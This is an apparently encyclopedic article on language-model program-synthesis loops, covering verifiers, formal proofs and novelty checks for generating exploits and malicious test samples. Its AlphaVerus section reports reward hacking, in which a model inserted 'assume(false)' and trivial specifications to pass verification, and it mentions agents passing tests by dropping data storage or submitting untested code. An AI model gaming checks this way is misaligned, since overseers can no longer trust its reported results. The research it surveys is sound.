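# Generate-verify-refine loops for writing code with specified properties, and their use in attack and defence research

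## What the loop is and where it came from

A generate-verify-refine loop is an automatic procedure for writing computer programs. A language model proposes a program, separate software tests it, and the model uses the result to try again. The loop ends when a program passes or the allowed attempts run out. Programmers use such loops for everyday coding, for fixing bugs and, in some safety-critical work, for writing code that comes with a mathematical proof. Some security researchers use them to produce malicious samples for testing malware scanners, and others use them to confirm and repair weaknesses in real software.

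### The parts of the loop

The generator is the language model that writes the candidate programs. The specification is a machine-checkable statement, such as a set of tests or a logical formula, of the properties a program must have to be accepted. The verifier is the automated procedure that accepts or rejects each candidate.

A verifier can combine several checks, and in security research it often has two, a behaviour check and a novelty check. The behaviour check tests what the program does, commonly by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the code's effects. The novelty check tests whether the program differs enough from those in the archive, the set of programs accepted so far. Comparing raw text would count trivial changes, such as an extra comment, as novelty, so the check can compare abstract syntax trees (ASTs). An AST represents a program's grammatical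 structure as a tree, without layout or comments. For example, the expression a + b × c becomes an addition node with a on one branch and a multiplication node on the other.

Feedback is whatever the verifier returns after a rejection, from a bare "no" to the exact input on which the program went wrong. The budget is the limit on attempts, time or money. Put together:

```
archive = programs accepted so far
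history = empty
for attempt = 1 to budget:
    candidate = generator(specification, history)
    passed, feedback = behaviour_check(candidate)
    if passed:
        passed, feedback = novelty_check(candidate, archive)
    if passed:
        add candidate to archive and stop
    add (candidate, feedback) to history
report failure
```

To collect many programs, a researcher repeats the procedure, each time with the enlarged archive. The task gets harder because each new program must differ from every program already in the archive.

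### A run by hand

One harmless task is to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) specifies that, for an input array A of n numbers, the output B must contain exactly the same numbers, with B[i] ≤ B[i+1] for 1 ≤ i < n.

Suppose the behaviour check tries four lists: [], [5], [2, 1] and [3, 1, 3]. The archive already holds two programs, an insertion sort (which places each number in turn into an ordered list) and a merge sort (which halves the list, sorts each half and interleaves the results). The novelty check replaces all variable names with placeholders and rejects any candidate whose AST then matches one in the archive. The generator's first candidate is a quicksort:

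```
def sort(a):
    if len(a) < 2: return a
    p = a[0]
    return sort([x for x in a if x < p]) + [p] + sort([x for x in a if x > p])
```

The code handles the first three lists correctly. On [3, 1, 3] it returns [1, 3], because it keeps only one copy of p along with the numbers below and above it. The behaviour check rejects the code, and the feedback consists of the input, the wrong output and the correct output.

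The second candidate is a merge sort with new variable names and a comment. It passes all four tests, but the novelty check rejects it because its tree, with placeholders in place of names, is identical to the archived merge sort's. For the third candidate, the generator goes back to the quicksort and replaces [p] with a list of every element equal to p. The function now returns [1, 3, 3], and its tree matches neither archived program's, so the archive grows to three programs.

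The first candidate failed the requirement to return "exactly the same numbers". A check for order alone would have accepted [1, 3], and would also accept a function that always returned an empty list. The third candidate has passed four tests, but the specification covers every possible list. Much of the loop's history concerns the difference between passing some tests and meeting the specification for every input.

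### Program synthesis and counterexamples

The aim is much older than language models. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a circuit from mathematical requirements. The wider task, in which a person states what a program should do and a computer works out how, became known as program synthesis. In the classical, deductive approach, the system proves that every input has an output that meets the specification. If the proof shows how to find that output, the system can extract a program from it. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published a well-known framework of this kind in 1980. Automated tools that could do this at scale proved difficult to build, as Alur and colleagues recount, and researchers turned to search.

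In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented a programming language called Sketch, whose synthesiser already had the shape of the modern loop. The programmer writes a partial program with holes in it, and the synthesiser fills the holes. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes this as a division of labour in which the programmer supplies the strategy and the machine supplies the low-level details. Formally, the synthesiser looks for hole values c such that

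∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

where P is the specification, S is the sketch and x ranges over all inputs of m bits. Checking every x against every c is hopeless for all but tiny programs. The method therefore uses two SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. The first solver finds a c that works on a small set of inputs, at the start just one random input. The second looks for any input on which the completed sketch still differs from P. If there is one, that input is a counterexample. It joins the set, and the first solver has to find a new c that handles it too. The name for this method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), "inductive" because the first solver generalises from examples.

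Alur and colleagues trace a plausible run of the loop for a function f(x, y) that returns the larger of two integers. The specification requires f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
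| 5 | if x ≤ y then y, else x | none: accepted | – | – |

The fourth candidate looks silly, but it gives the right answer on all three inputs collected by then. Each counterexample rules out every program that fails on that input, not just the current candidate, so the method needs few of them. Solar-Lezama and colleagues needed 59 rounds to synthesise a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, although there are 2^64 possible inputs. In their benchmarks, the number of rounds grew with the number of bits in the holes, not with the size of the input space.

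This version of the loop is guaranteed to end, because each of the 2^m inputs can turn up as a counterexample at most once. If the first solver finds no c that works for the inputs collected so far, then the sketch has no correct completion.

Both guarantees depend on a finite search space. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a family of such methods as a dialogue between a learner, which proposes programs, and an oracle, which answers queries about them. The dialogue is guaranteed to terminate if there are finitely many candidate programs, but not if there are infinitely many. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of query. A correctness query asks whether the program is correct, and the oracle must either confirm that it is or produce a counterexample. A counterexample query asks only whether the oracle can find a fault, so a reply that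 it found none does not prove the program correct. A verifier built on tests, like the one in the sorting example, can answer only counterexample queries.

### A language model as the generator

For years the generator was symbolic. *Program Synthesis*, a survey published by Microsoft, groups the common techniques into enumerative search, constraint solving, stochastic search and deduction from examples. Evolutionary search, which varies and recombines earlier programs, was later used to steer language models too. According to *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (Khan, Gulwani and colleagues, 2025), symbolic generators find only programs that a fixed, specially designed language can express, and they struggle with large ones. A language model can write in any common programming language and can start from a request in plain English, but Khan and colleagues write that such models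 "can fail unpredictably".

*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (2023) was an early attempt to join the two traditions by combining a language model with counterexample-guided synthesis. More recently, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write heuristics for planning problems, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. A simple planner moves repeatedly to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, and it gets stuck if there is none. The specification therefore required every state the planner could reach in this way to have a neighbour with a lower estimate. When a candidate failed, the checker stopped at once and returned the state where the planner would get stuck, along with the estimates for that state and its neighbours. The next prompt also contained every earlier candidate and the reason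 it had failed.

Over 30 runs in ten planning domains, the model needed 101 candidates, about 3.4 per run. The best earlier method drew 25 candidates per domain and kept the one with the highest score. Evaluation took 10.75 minutes per domain, against 206.25 CPU-hours for the earlier method. Part of the saving in candidates arose because the earlier method drew all 25 even on easy domains. The verifier was weaker than a solver. It stopped checking a training task after 30 seconds and counted the candidate as correct if no fault had appeared by then. This makes the check a counterexample query in Jha and Seshia's sense.

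Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared leading symbolic tools with two language models on four kinds of formal problem, which helps show how much is lost when a language model replaces the symbolic generator. They ran Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model, repeatedly until a verifier accepted its answer or 10 minutes had passed (15 for the recursive functions). OpenAI's GPT-5 got one attempt per problem.

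| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | Qwen, repeated | GPT-5, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines from temporal logic | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Functions from a formula and a grammar | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

(In the first row, the two models' figures come from the better of two output formats.) Both models have since fallen well behind the frontier, so their scores are less instructive than the way Qwen failed. On one recursive function it produced only two distinct programs in 516 attempts, and on another it produced seven in 414. Of its 1,120 failed answers on that task, 619 were invalid code, which the symbolic tool cannot produce. An enumerating synthesiser works through the space of programs in order, so a long failed search rules out many programs, whereas hundreds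 of failed attempts by a language model may rule out only two.

Egolf and colleagues wanted to test the models on their own, so they sent the same prompt every time without mentioning earlier rejections. Their result is therefore a fair indication of how a loop performs without feedback. Adding past failures to the prompt can steer the model towards something different, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will cover the search space.

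### Three neighbouring methods

The simplest alternative is single-shot generation, which takes the model's first answer. *ATLAS* (2026) compared the two approaches on binary lifting, which translates compiled machine code back into the form a compiler uses internally. The first draft ran correctly in 56.9% of cases. Five rounds of feedback raised this to 94.5%, and two more added only half a percentage point. With a stricter verifier, single-shot generation can fail every time. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), no case study reached a fully verified result in a single pass.

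Many of the gains over a single attempt could come from the extra attempts, though, and not from the refining. The natural control is best-of-N sampling, which draws many independent samples and picks one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, treats sampling and refinement as separate strategies that some systems combine, and reports that the first one to three rounds of refinement usually bring the largest gains. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) made a fair comparison by giving both strategies the same budget on small code models, and fresh samples beat self-repair. At the smallest sizes, feedback made the results worse. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), also on small models, tested parts of the feedback separately and found that showing a model its failed code again did not help, but facts about how the code had failed when it ran were useful.

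Pereira and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but they used a much stronger model and far more exact feedback, and their comparison did not equalise budgets. The refining step plausibly helps capable models, but this evidence does not cleanly measure how much.

The loop also differs from self-critique, in which the model reviews its own work without an outside check. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction and found that it lowered performance on reasoning tasks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that self-critique often did worse than a first guess, and that performance rose when a sound external verifier judged the answers instead. Performance could also rise without any critique if the model made many guesses and the verifier picked a correct one.

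Those models are now old, and more recent results are less negative. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-correction with self-checking fixes more answers than it breaks, although the models get worse over successive rounds at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) trains a model to find and correct its own coding errors without running any code at inference time. Unneeded repairs can still break working code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which refinement without execution, or edits by a reviewing agent, introduced faults into programs that had already passed their tests.

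For a check to count as an outside check, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires an observation from outside the inference that produced the candidate. A critique from a second call to a model does not qualify merely because the call is separate. Running the code may not be enough either, if the model also wrote the tests. The expected answers in a test have to come from somewhere other than the model's own understanding of the task, or the test will repeat the model's mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by coding agents on engineering simulation problems. In one, the solver passed the agent's own tests but failed all six independent checks. In 15, the agent changed the code after its last test and submitted the new version without testing it.

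### Why novelty belongs in the specification

Security researchers need generated programs to differ in structure, which doesn't matter in ordinary programming, because they use the programs to test detectors. These are tools that classify software as malicious or benign, often from patterns in the code. If a hundred test samples share the same structure, a detector can catch or miss all of them because of a single pattern. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for checking structure as well as behaviour when they generated malicious agent tools, which are third-party packages that an AI agent can load and use.

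Suppose a detector recognises any given program structure with probability p. The measured detection rate has variance p(1 − p)/n over n structurally unrelated samples, but p(1 − p) over n copies of one structure, however large n is, because the copies amount to a single observation. For p = 0.5 and a hundred samples, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second. Real collections fall between these extremes, and a novelty check is meant to move them closer to the case of unrelated samples.

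Language models make the problem worse because they repeat themselves, as Qwen did in Egolf and colleagues' experiment. Variety is also useful to an attacker, because being able to recognize one sample then does little to help a scanner recognize the next.

Some security tasks don't need the second check. An exploit is an input or program that shows a vulnerability can be used. To find out whether a reported flaw is real, a maintainer needs only an exploit that works, so the behaviour check is the whole specification.

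## Checking what a program does

A loop is no more trustworthy than its behaviour check, because the generator keeps producing programs until one passes. Checks range from parsing, which takes a fraction of a second but reveals almost nothing about behaviour, to a mathematical proof that covers every possible input.

### From parsing to proof

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What stays open | Cost |
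|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and compiling | The code | The code is well formed | Almost everything about its behaviour | A fraction of a second |
| Static analysis | The code and a set of rules | No rule matched | Flaws outside the rules, or that appear only at run time | Seconds to minutes for a thousand files |
| Unit and property-based tests | The code, inputs, and expected answers or general rules | The code is right on those inputs | Other inputs and untested requirements | Running time, plus the work of writing tests |
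| Sandboxed run | The code and a prepared environment | The recorded effects occurred | Other inputs and environments | Seconds to minutes per run |
| Differential check | One test and two versions of a program | The outcome depends on the difference between the versions | Which part of the difference matters | Two runs, and access to both versions |
| Formal proof | The code, a formal specification and a proof | The specification holds for every permitted input | Whether the specification is the right one | Often many model calls, or expert labour |

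The faulty quicksort from the previous section, which lost repeated numbers, illustrates what these checks can catch. It parses correctly. A static analyser, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it, would probably find nothing wrong. Unit tests compare outputs with expected answers on chosen inputs, so they catch the fault only if one of those inputs contains a repeat. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule for all inputs, such as "the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input", and a tool tests the rule on many generated inputs. Random lists of small numbers would expose the fault almost at once. Proving that the program follows this rule would be impossible, since it breaks the rule on lists with repeats.

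Many faulty programs still parse. Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging*, generated scripts for OpenROAD, an open-source tool for laying out chips. Only 50.8% of the scripts that passed a syntax check ran without an error. Tests are a much better check, but they cover only the requirements that somebody thought to test. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed the tests.

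The record of a sandboxed run can include the program's output, its exit status and the files it touched. One recorded run is enough to prove that something can happen, for instance that an exploit reads a file it should not be able to reach. Like tests, though, runs cannot rule out behaviour they did not cover, so sandboxed execution gives much stronger evidence that an attack works than that a program is safe.

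A crash or a leaked file may still have a cause other than the suspected flaw. A differential check addresses this by running the same test on two versions of a program. For a repair, the test must fail on the original program and succeed on the altered one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, require the opposite for an exploit, which must work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. This rules out an "exploit" that would crash any version of the program. They note that the method works poorly when no patch is available or when the patch also changes unrelated things.

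### Clean to a scanner, open to attack

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) measured how much exploitable code static analysis misses. They collected 1,355 Python files from three security datasets and scanned them with two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep. The scan took 77 seconds and flagged 701 files. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, then examined each of the 654 unflagged files five times, and the researchers kept every weakness it reported in at least three of the five runs. This gave 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent, running on the same model, tried to exploit each one inside a container with no network access, again with five runs and a majority vote.

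The agent confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that both scanners had passed. Counting partial successes raises the share to 14.5%. The agent did not trigger 208 of the other suspected weaknesses, but this doesn't prove that they are harmless.

Neither percentage estimates how much ordinary code is exploitable. The agent attacked only weaknesses the model had flagged, so the true share in these files could be higher. But the files came from collections built around security problems, and 106 of the 120 confirmed cases came from one collection, RedCode. In SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of programming tasks, the agent confirmed 2 of the 37 flagged weaknesses.

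The shared model may also have inflated the count. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of two kinds of weak random number generation, often by showing only that the generator was not cryptographic. It confirmed no cases of code injection, which is usually far more serious.

Even so, a clean scan is poor evidence of safety. Both scanners missed several kinds of weakness that the agent confirmed, including passwords stored with hashes that are too quick to compute. The two agents used 96 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and almost 29 hours to produce this stronger evidence.

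### Language models as judges

Some behaviour is hard to capture in a fixed test. For example, an attack on a database may leak data while the website returns a page that looks normal, and nobody can list in advance every form the leaked data might take. A language model can instead read the output alongside a description of the flaw and judge whether the attack worked. It can also compare a formal specification with the English request behind it, which no conventional tool can do.

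Such a judge is easier to fool than a test. *Beyond LLM Judge*, a 2026 paper on translating mathematics into formal language, gives the example of a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. When the formal statement was translated back into ordinary mathematics, it passed as faithful. A later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory hypotheses, so the proof showed nothing about the zeros.

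The remedy was a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. Where a mechanical check like this exists, it makes sense to run it as well as the judge, or before it.

### Cheap checks first

A layered verifier runs its least resource-intensive checks first, so that a judge sees only what the earlier checks could not settle. Liu and colleagues built one for CVE2PoC, a system that reads the public description of a known vulnerability and writes an exploit to reproduce it. One of the system's two loops repairs the exploit's code, and the other revises the plan of attack when the plan seems wrong.

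The verifier first checks how the run ended and rejects the exploit if the script had a syntax error, lacked a required module or timed out. Otherwise, it searches the output for a success marker or specific evidence, such as confirmation that a file now exists. A language model judges the remaining cases.

Using DeepSeek-V3.2, CVE2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 JavaScript vulnerabilities and 54.3% of 230 vulnerabilities in three languages. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge, the most expensive check per use, success on the JavaScript set fell to 75.2% and token use rose from 6.1 million to 10.5 million. Without the judge, keyword matching misclassified some results, so the loop spent extra attempts on exploits that already worked.

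There are two reasons to treat the success rates with some caution. First, the generated exploit prints the success marker itself, so a script could print it without exploiting anything. A secret that the exploit has to retrieve from the target would be harder to fake. Second, none of the three layers runs the exploit on the patched version, although Liu and colleagues list failure there as a requirement, so some of the accepted exploits might fail a differential check.

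Jayasuriya and colleagues went further and moved all checking ahead of execution, because every run of the chip-design tool is slow. Their verifier has four layers:

1. The script must parse.
2. It must obtain objects in a valid order. A script cannot use a wire, for example, before it has fetched the block of circuitry that contains the wire.
3. The functions it calls must match the tool's documented interface.
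4. A language model judges whether the script completes the task, but only if the script has passed everything else.

| Verifier | Accepted scripts that ran | Working scripts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | 50.8% | 100% |
| Object order and function calls | 80.7% | 96.8% |
| All four layers | 84.9% | 90.9% |

The structural checks account for most of the performance. Adding the judge raises the first figure by about four points and lowers the second by about six, so its benefit depends on whether a bad acceptance is worse than a wasted candidate.

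In another test, 20% of the scripts that the verifier accepted failed when they ran. Jayasuriya and colleagues cut this to 6.7% with an extra filter, which looks for suspicious function names, an unstable history of repairs and calls that no layer could check. Looking for unchecked calls would be useful in any verifier, since a pass means little if the check covered only part of the program. All these figures count a script as working if it ran without an error, even if it did the wrong thing.

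### Writing code together with its proof

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean generating both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The paper tests this task in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a verifier to Rust, a mainstream language. Both pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for logic and arithmetic. Lean is a proof assistant, in which the author has to write out more of the proof.

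This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= result
  {
    if nums[k] > result { result := nums[k]; }
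    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line states what the method may assume, here that the list is not empty. The "ensures" lines state what it must return, here a number from the list that no other number in the list exceeds. Together these lines form the specification, which a person or an earlier step of the process fixes before the loop begins.

The model writes everything between the outer braces, including the "invariant" lines, which state facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. The last invariant is that the result is at least as large as each of the first k numbers. The loop ends when k equals the length of the list, so the invariant then covers the whole list and implies the final requirement. Dafny checks that each invariant is true before the loop starts, that a pass through the loop keeps it true, and that the loop must end.

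In the benchmark, each file has marked gaps for the code and the proof. The model fills the gaps, a script screens the new text for known forms of cheating, and the language's verifier checks the assembled file. Any error messages go back to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks.

The screening is necessary because these languages let developers skip proofs they haven't finished. In Dafny, "assume false" makes the verifier accept a contradiction, and every later claim follows from it. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace a hard requirement with "ensures true".

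*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects a file if any original "requires" or "ensures" clause is missing or altered, searches for bypass constructs, and runs Dafny. A language model then looks for subtler tricks, such as a redefined condition that is always true. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that proves that C programs finish running. It similarly checks that the model has left the original program unchanged, since a proof about an altered program would not show that the original finishes. The loop succeeded on 333 of 358 programs.

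### AlphaVerus and the cost of weak screening

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, show what can happen without these safeguards. They wanted a model to write Verus code at a time when hardly any existed to learn from. Their system used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to translate Dafny programs into Verus, and it put successful translations into later prompts as examples. When every translation of a program failed, the system searched through a tree of possible repairs, favouring files with a high score:

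score = (verified functions − α × errors − β × warnings) / all functions

α and β set the size of the penalties. If a file has three functions, and two verify while the third causes a single error, the file scores (2 − α)/3.

Three filters then checked each verified translation. One searched its text for constructs on a list of known bypasses, and another used a model to compare the translation with its source. The third was an adversarial test in which a model tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If the trivial program passed the verifier, the specification was too weak and the system discarded the translation.

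About 45% of the 562 source programs yielded examples. Using the tree search and given these examples in its prompt, the same Llama model solved 32.9% of 85 Verus tasks, up from 11.8%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. One translation that used "assume(false)" entered the pool of examples, later translations copied it, and soon the model was using it everywhere. A loop that learns from its own accepted output can thus turn one verifier error into hundreds. The number of verified files kept rising while the number of correct ones levelled off. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task. Blocking "assume(false)" led to other hacks, including trivial specifications and a rare debugging option that allows infinite loops.

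### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications, about half of them new, and ran nine models on most of them. In their headline success rates, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

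The set of tasks differed between languages, and models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest language, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% in it.

Results have since improved greatly, especially in Lean. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3 model proved 4.9% in a single attempt (Ye et al., 2026, *VERINA*). *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that had each proved at least 84.7% of the same set by November 2026, including one with a reported score of 100%. All four revise their work using Lean's error messages. General-purpose models with 128 attempts per task proved between 10.6% and 19.6%. These figures come from separate reports with different models and budgets, so they don't isolate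 the effect of feedback.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison between independent attempts and repair. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of 200 Verus problems with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair.

The full benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems and tests writing code, specifications and proofs separately. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When it was given correct code and a correct specification, it proved that the code met the specification for 13.8%. Starting from only the English description, it produced all three parts correctly for 6.8%.

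Whole projects are also harder than single functions. *Vero* (2026) contains 43 multi-module Lean projects, and the best agent fully solved 27. The strongest agents met more than 80% of the individual specifications but struggled to find facts that several modules could share and to keep the whole project consistent.

### When the specification is too weak

A proof is only as useful as the specification it refers to. Suppose that the specification of the Max method required only that the result not be negative. Dafny would then accept this:

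```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0, so the program is useless even though the proof is valid. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind. Less obvious gaps in the specification are just as damaging. If it required only that the result be in the list, the method could return the first number every time. If it required only that no number in the list exceed the result, the method could return the sum of the absolute values.

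Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often "verified" programs specify little or nothing about their results. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a reproduction of a published system that writes Dafny and converts it to Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% contained no "ensures" clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification.

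Dafny's results were correct, but the published prompt did not include an instruction to write such clauses, so there was little to prove beyond the code being well formed and certain to finish. A clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, so 1.9% is not the share of good specifications. Even so, the "99.1% verified" figure alone is badly misleading about what the proofs covered. In the researchers' own system, every accepted program has a clause linked to the specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

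Benchmarks have the same problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. A good way to find such gaps is to give the specification wrong answers, which it should reject. Xie and colleagues did this and found 60 incomplete specifications in their own collection. For the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, the original specification accepted the impossible answer [-9, -8].

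It is risky to let a model derive the specification from code that may be faulty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications generated from incorrect code. Some passed verification against the incorrect program, usually because the program's error had misled the model and less often because the specification was only too loose. For GPT-5.5, misled specifications made up 82% of these false passes. The expected behaviour therefore has to come from the original requirement, as the expected answers in a test do.

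Even a specification that captures the right answers can omit other things that users need. Breen and colleagues' system produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy contest problems, but only 32 of them passed the contest's own tests after conversion to Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, which the specification did not limit, and none gave a wrong answer. On the medium problems, 6 of 52 verified programs passed. Some of the slowness came from the conversion, and some from algorithms that were easy to verify but inefficient.

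Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter, even though a machine can check the proofs without anyone reading them.

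## Checking whether a program is structurally new

A behaviour check would accept the same correct program every time it appeared, so the novelty check has to detect repeats, including those that only look new.

### Why models repeat themselves

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a language model a small program that steers an agent around a grid, asked for a changed version, and fed each answer back in for 300 rounds. They accepted every valid change, so selection by score could not make the programs converge on one solution. To separate structure from detail, they reduced each program to a skeleton by replacing its actions, directions and sensor tests with placeholders.

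In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. Most of the apparent variety came from swaps within the same skeleton, such as "left" for "right", and many chains repeated in short cycles. Prompt wording and the choice of model affected how fast the programs converged, but not whether they did. An older method, which replaces a random branch of the program with random code, did not converge in a comparable way.

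Much of this lost variety seems to come from the learned weights and from the data used in post-training, the stage in which developers tune a model to be helpful and correct, according to analyses cited in *PRISM* (2026). One proposed cause, according to *Sample What You Say* (2026), is that preference data favour typical answers. Another is sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. The same paper describes models that keep giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, even though they correctly describe the distribution they should draw from. A model may therefore have learned many ways to write a program and still keep writing the same one.

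The repetition is easy to miss because the text keeps changing. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which an agent edits the training code of a machine-learning experiment and keeps whatever raises the score. The agent kept editing different lines but proposed the same few kinds of change. Meanwhile, the gap between the gains inside the loop and the gains on independent tests widened.

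### Four types of clone

Software engineers call copied or equivalent code a clone and grade clones in four types, which Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *GraftyVul*, use to compare vulnerable programs. This function adds up a list of numbers:

```
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

| Clone | Relation to the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Exact copy, apart from layout and comments | The same code with a comment on top |
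| Type 2 | Copy with new names or values | "xs" becomes "prices" and "s" becomes "result" |
| Type 3 | Copy with some lines added, removed or altered | An extra line returns 0 at once for an empty list |
| Type 4 | Same behaviour, unrelated text | The function returns the first number plus the total of the rest, by calling itself |

Every program in the archive has passed the same behaviour check, so any two of them do roughly the same thing. The novelty check should therefore produce an archive of Type 4 clones. If renaming counted as novelty, the generator could easily fill the archive with Type 2 clones, which would still count as a single test sample.

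### Comparing syntax trees

The novelty check in the sorting example rejected only identical trees, so a single extra line would have been enough to pass. Hu and colleagues use a graded measure instead, which works as follows:

1. Parse the program into an AST.
2. Take each node of the tree together with everything beneath it. This subtree might be an "if" statement with its whole body.
3. Replace variable names and literal values with placeholders, so that "x > 3" and "price > 10" become the same subtree.
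4. Drop the very small subtrees, such as a lone variable, because almost every program contains them.
5. Count how often each remaining subtree occurs.

If A_s and B_s are the numbers of times that subtree s occurs in programs A and B, their similarity is

J(A, B) = Σ_s min(A_s, B_s) / Σ_s max(A_s, B_s)

This is a form of Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap between two collections divided by the size of their union. It is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the programs share no subtree. Suppose that two small programs for searching a list contain four kinds of subtree between them:

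| Subtree | A | B | Smaller count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "if" that returns a value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A comparison with the list's length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A "for" loop with its body | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A "while" loop with its body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 5 |

The similarity is J = 2/5 = 0.4. The verifier computes J between the candidate and every archived program for the same behaviour, and rejects the candidate if the highest value exceeds a threshold τ. Hu and colleagues set τ at 0.7, so B would pass if A were the most similar program in the archive.

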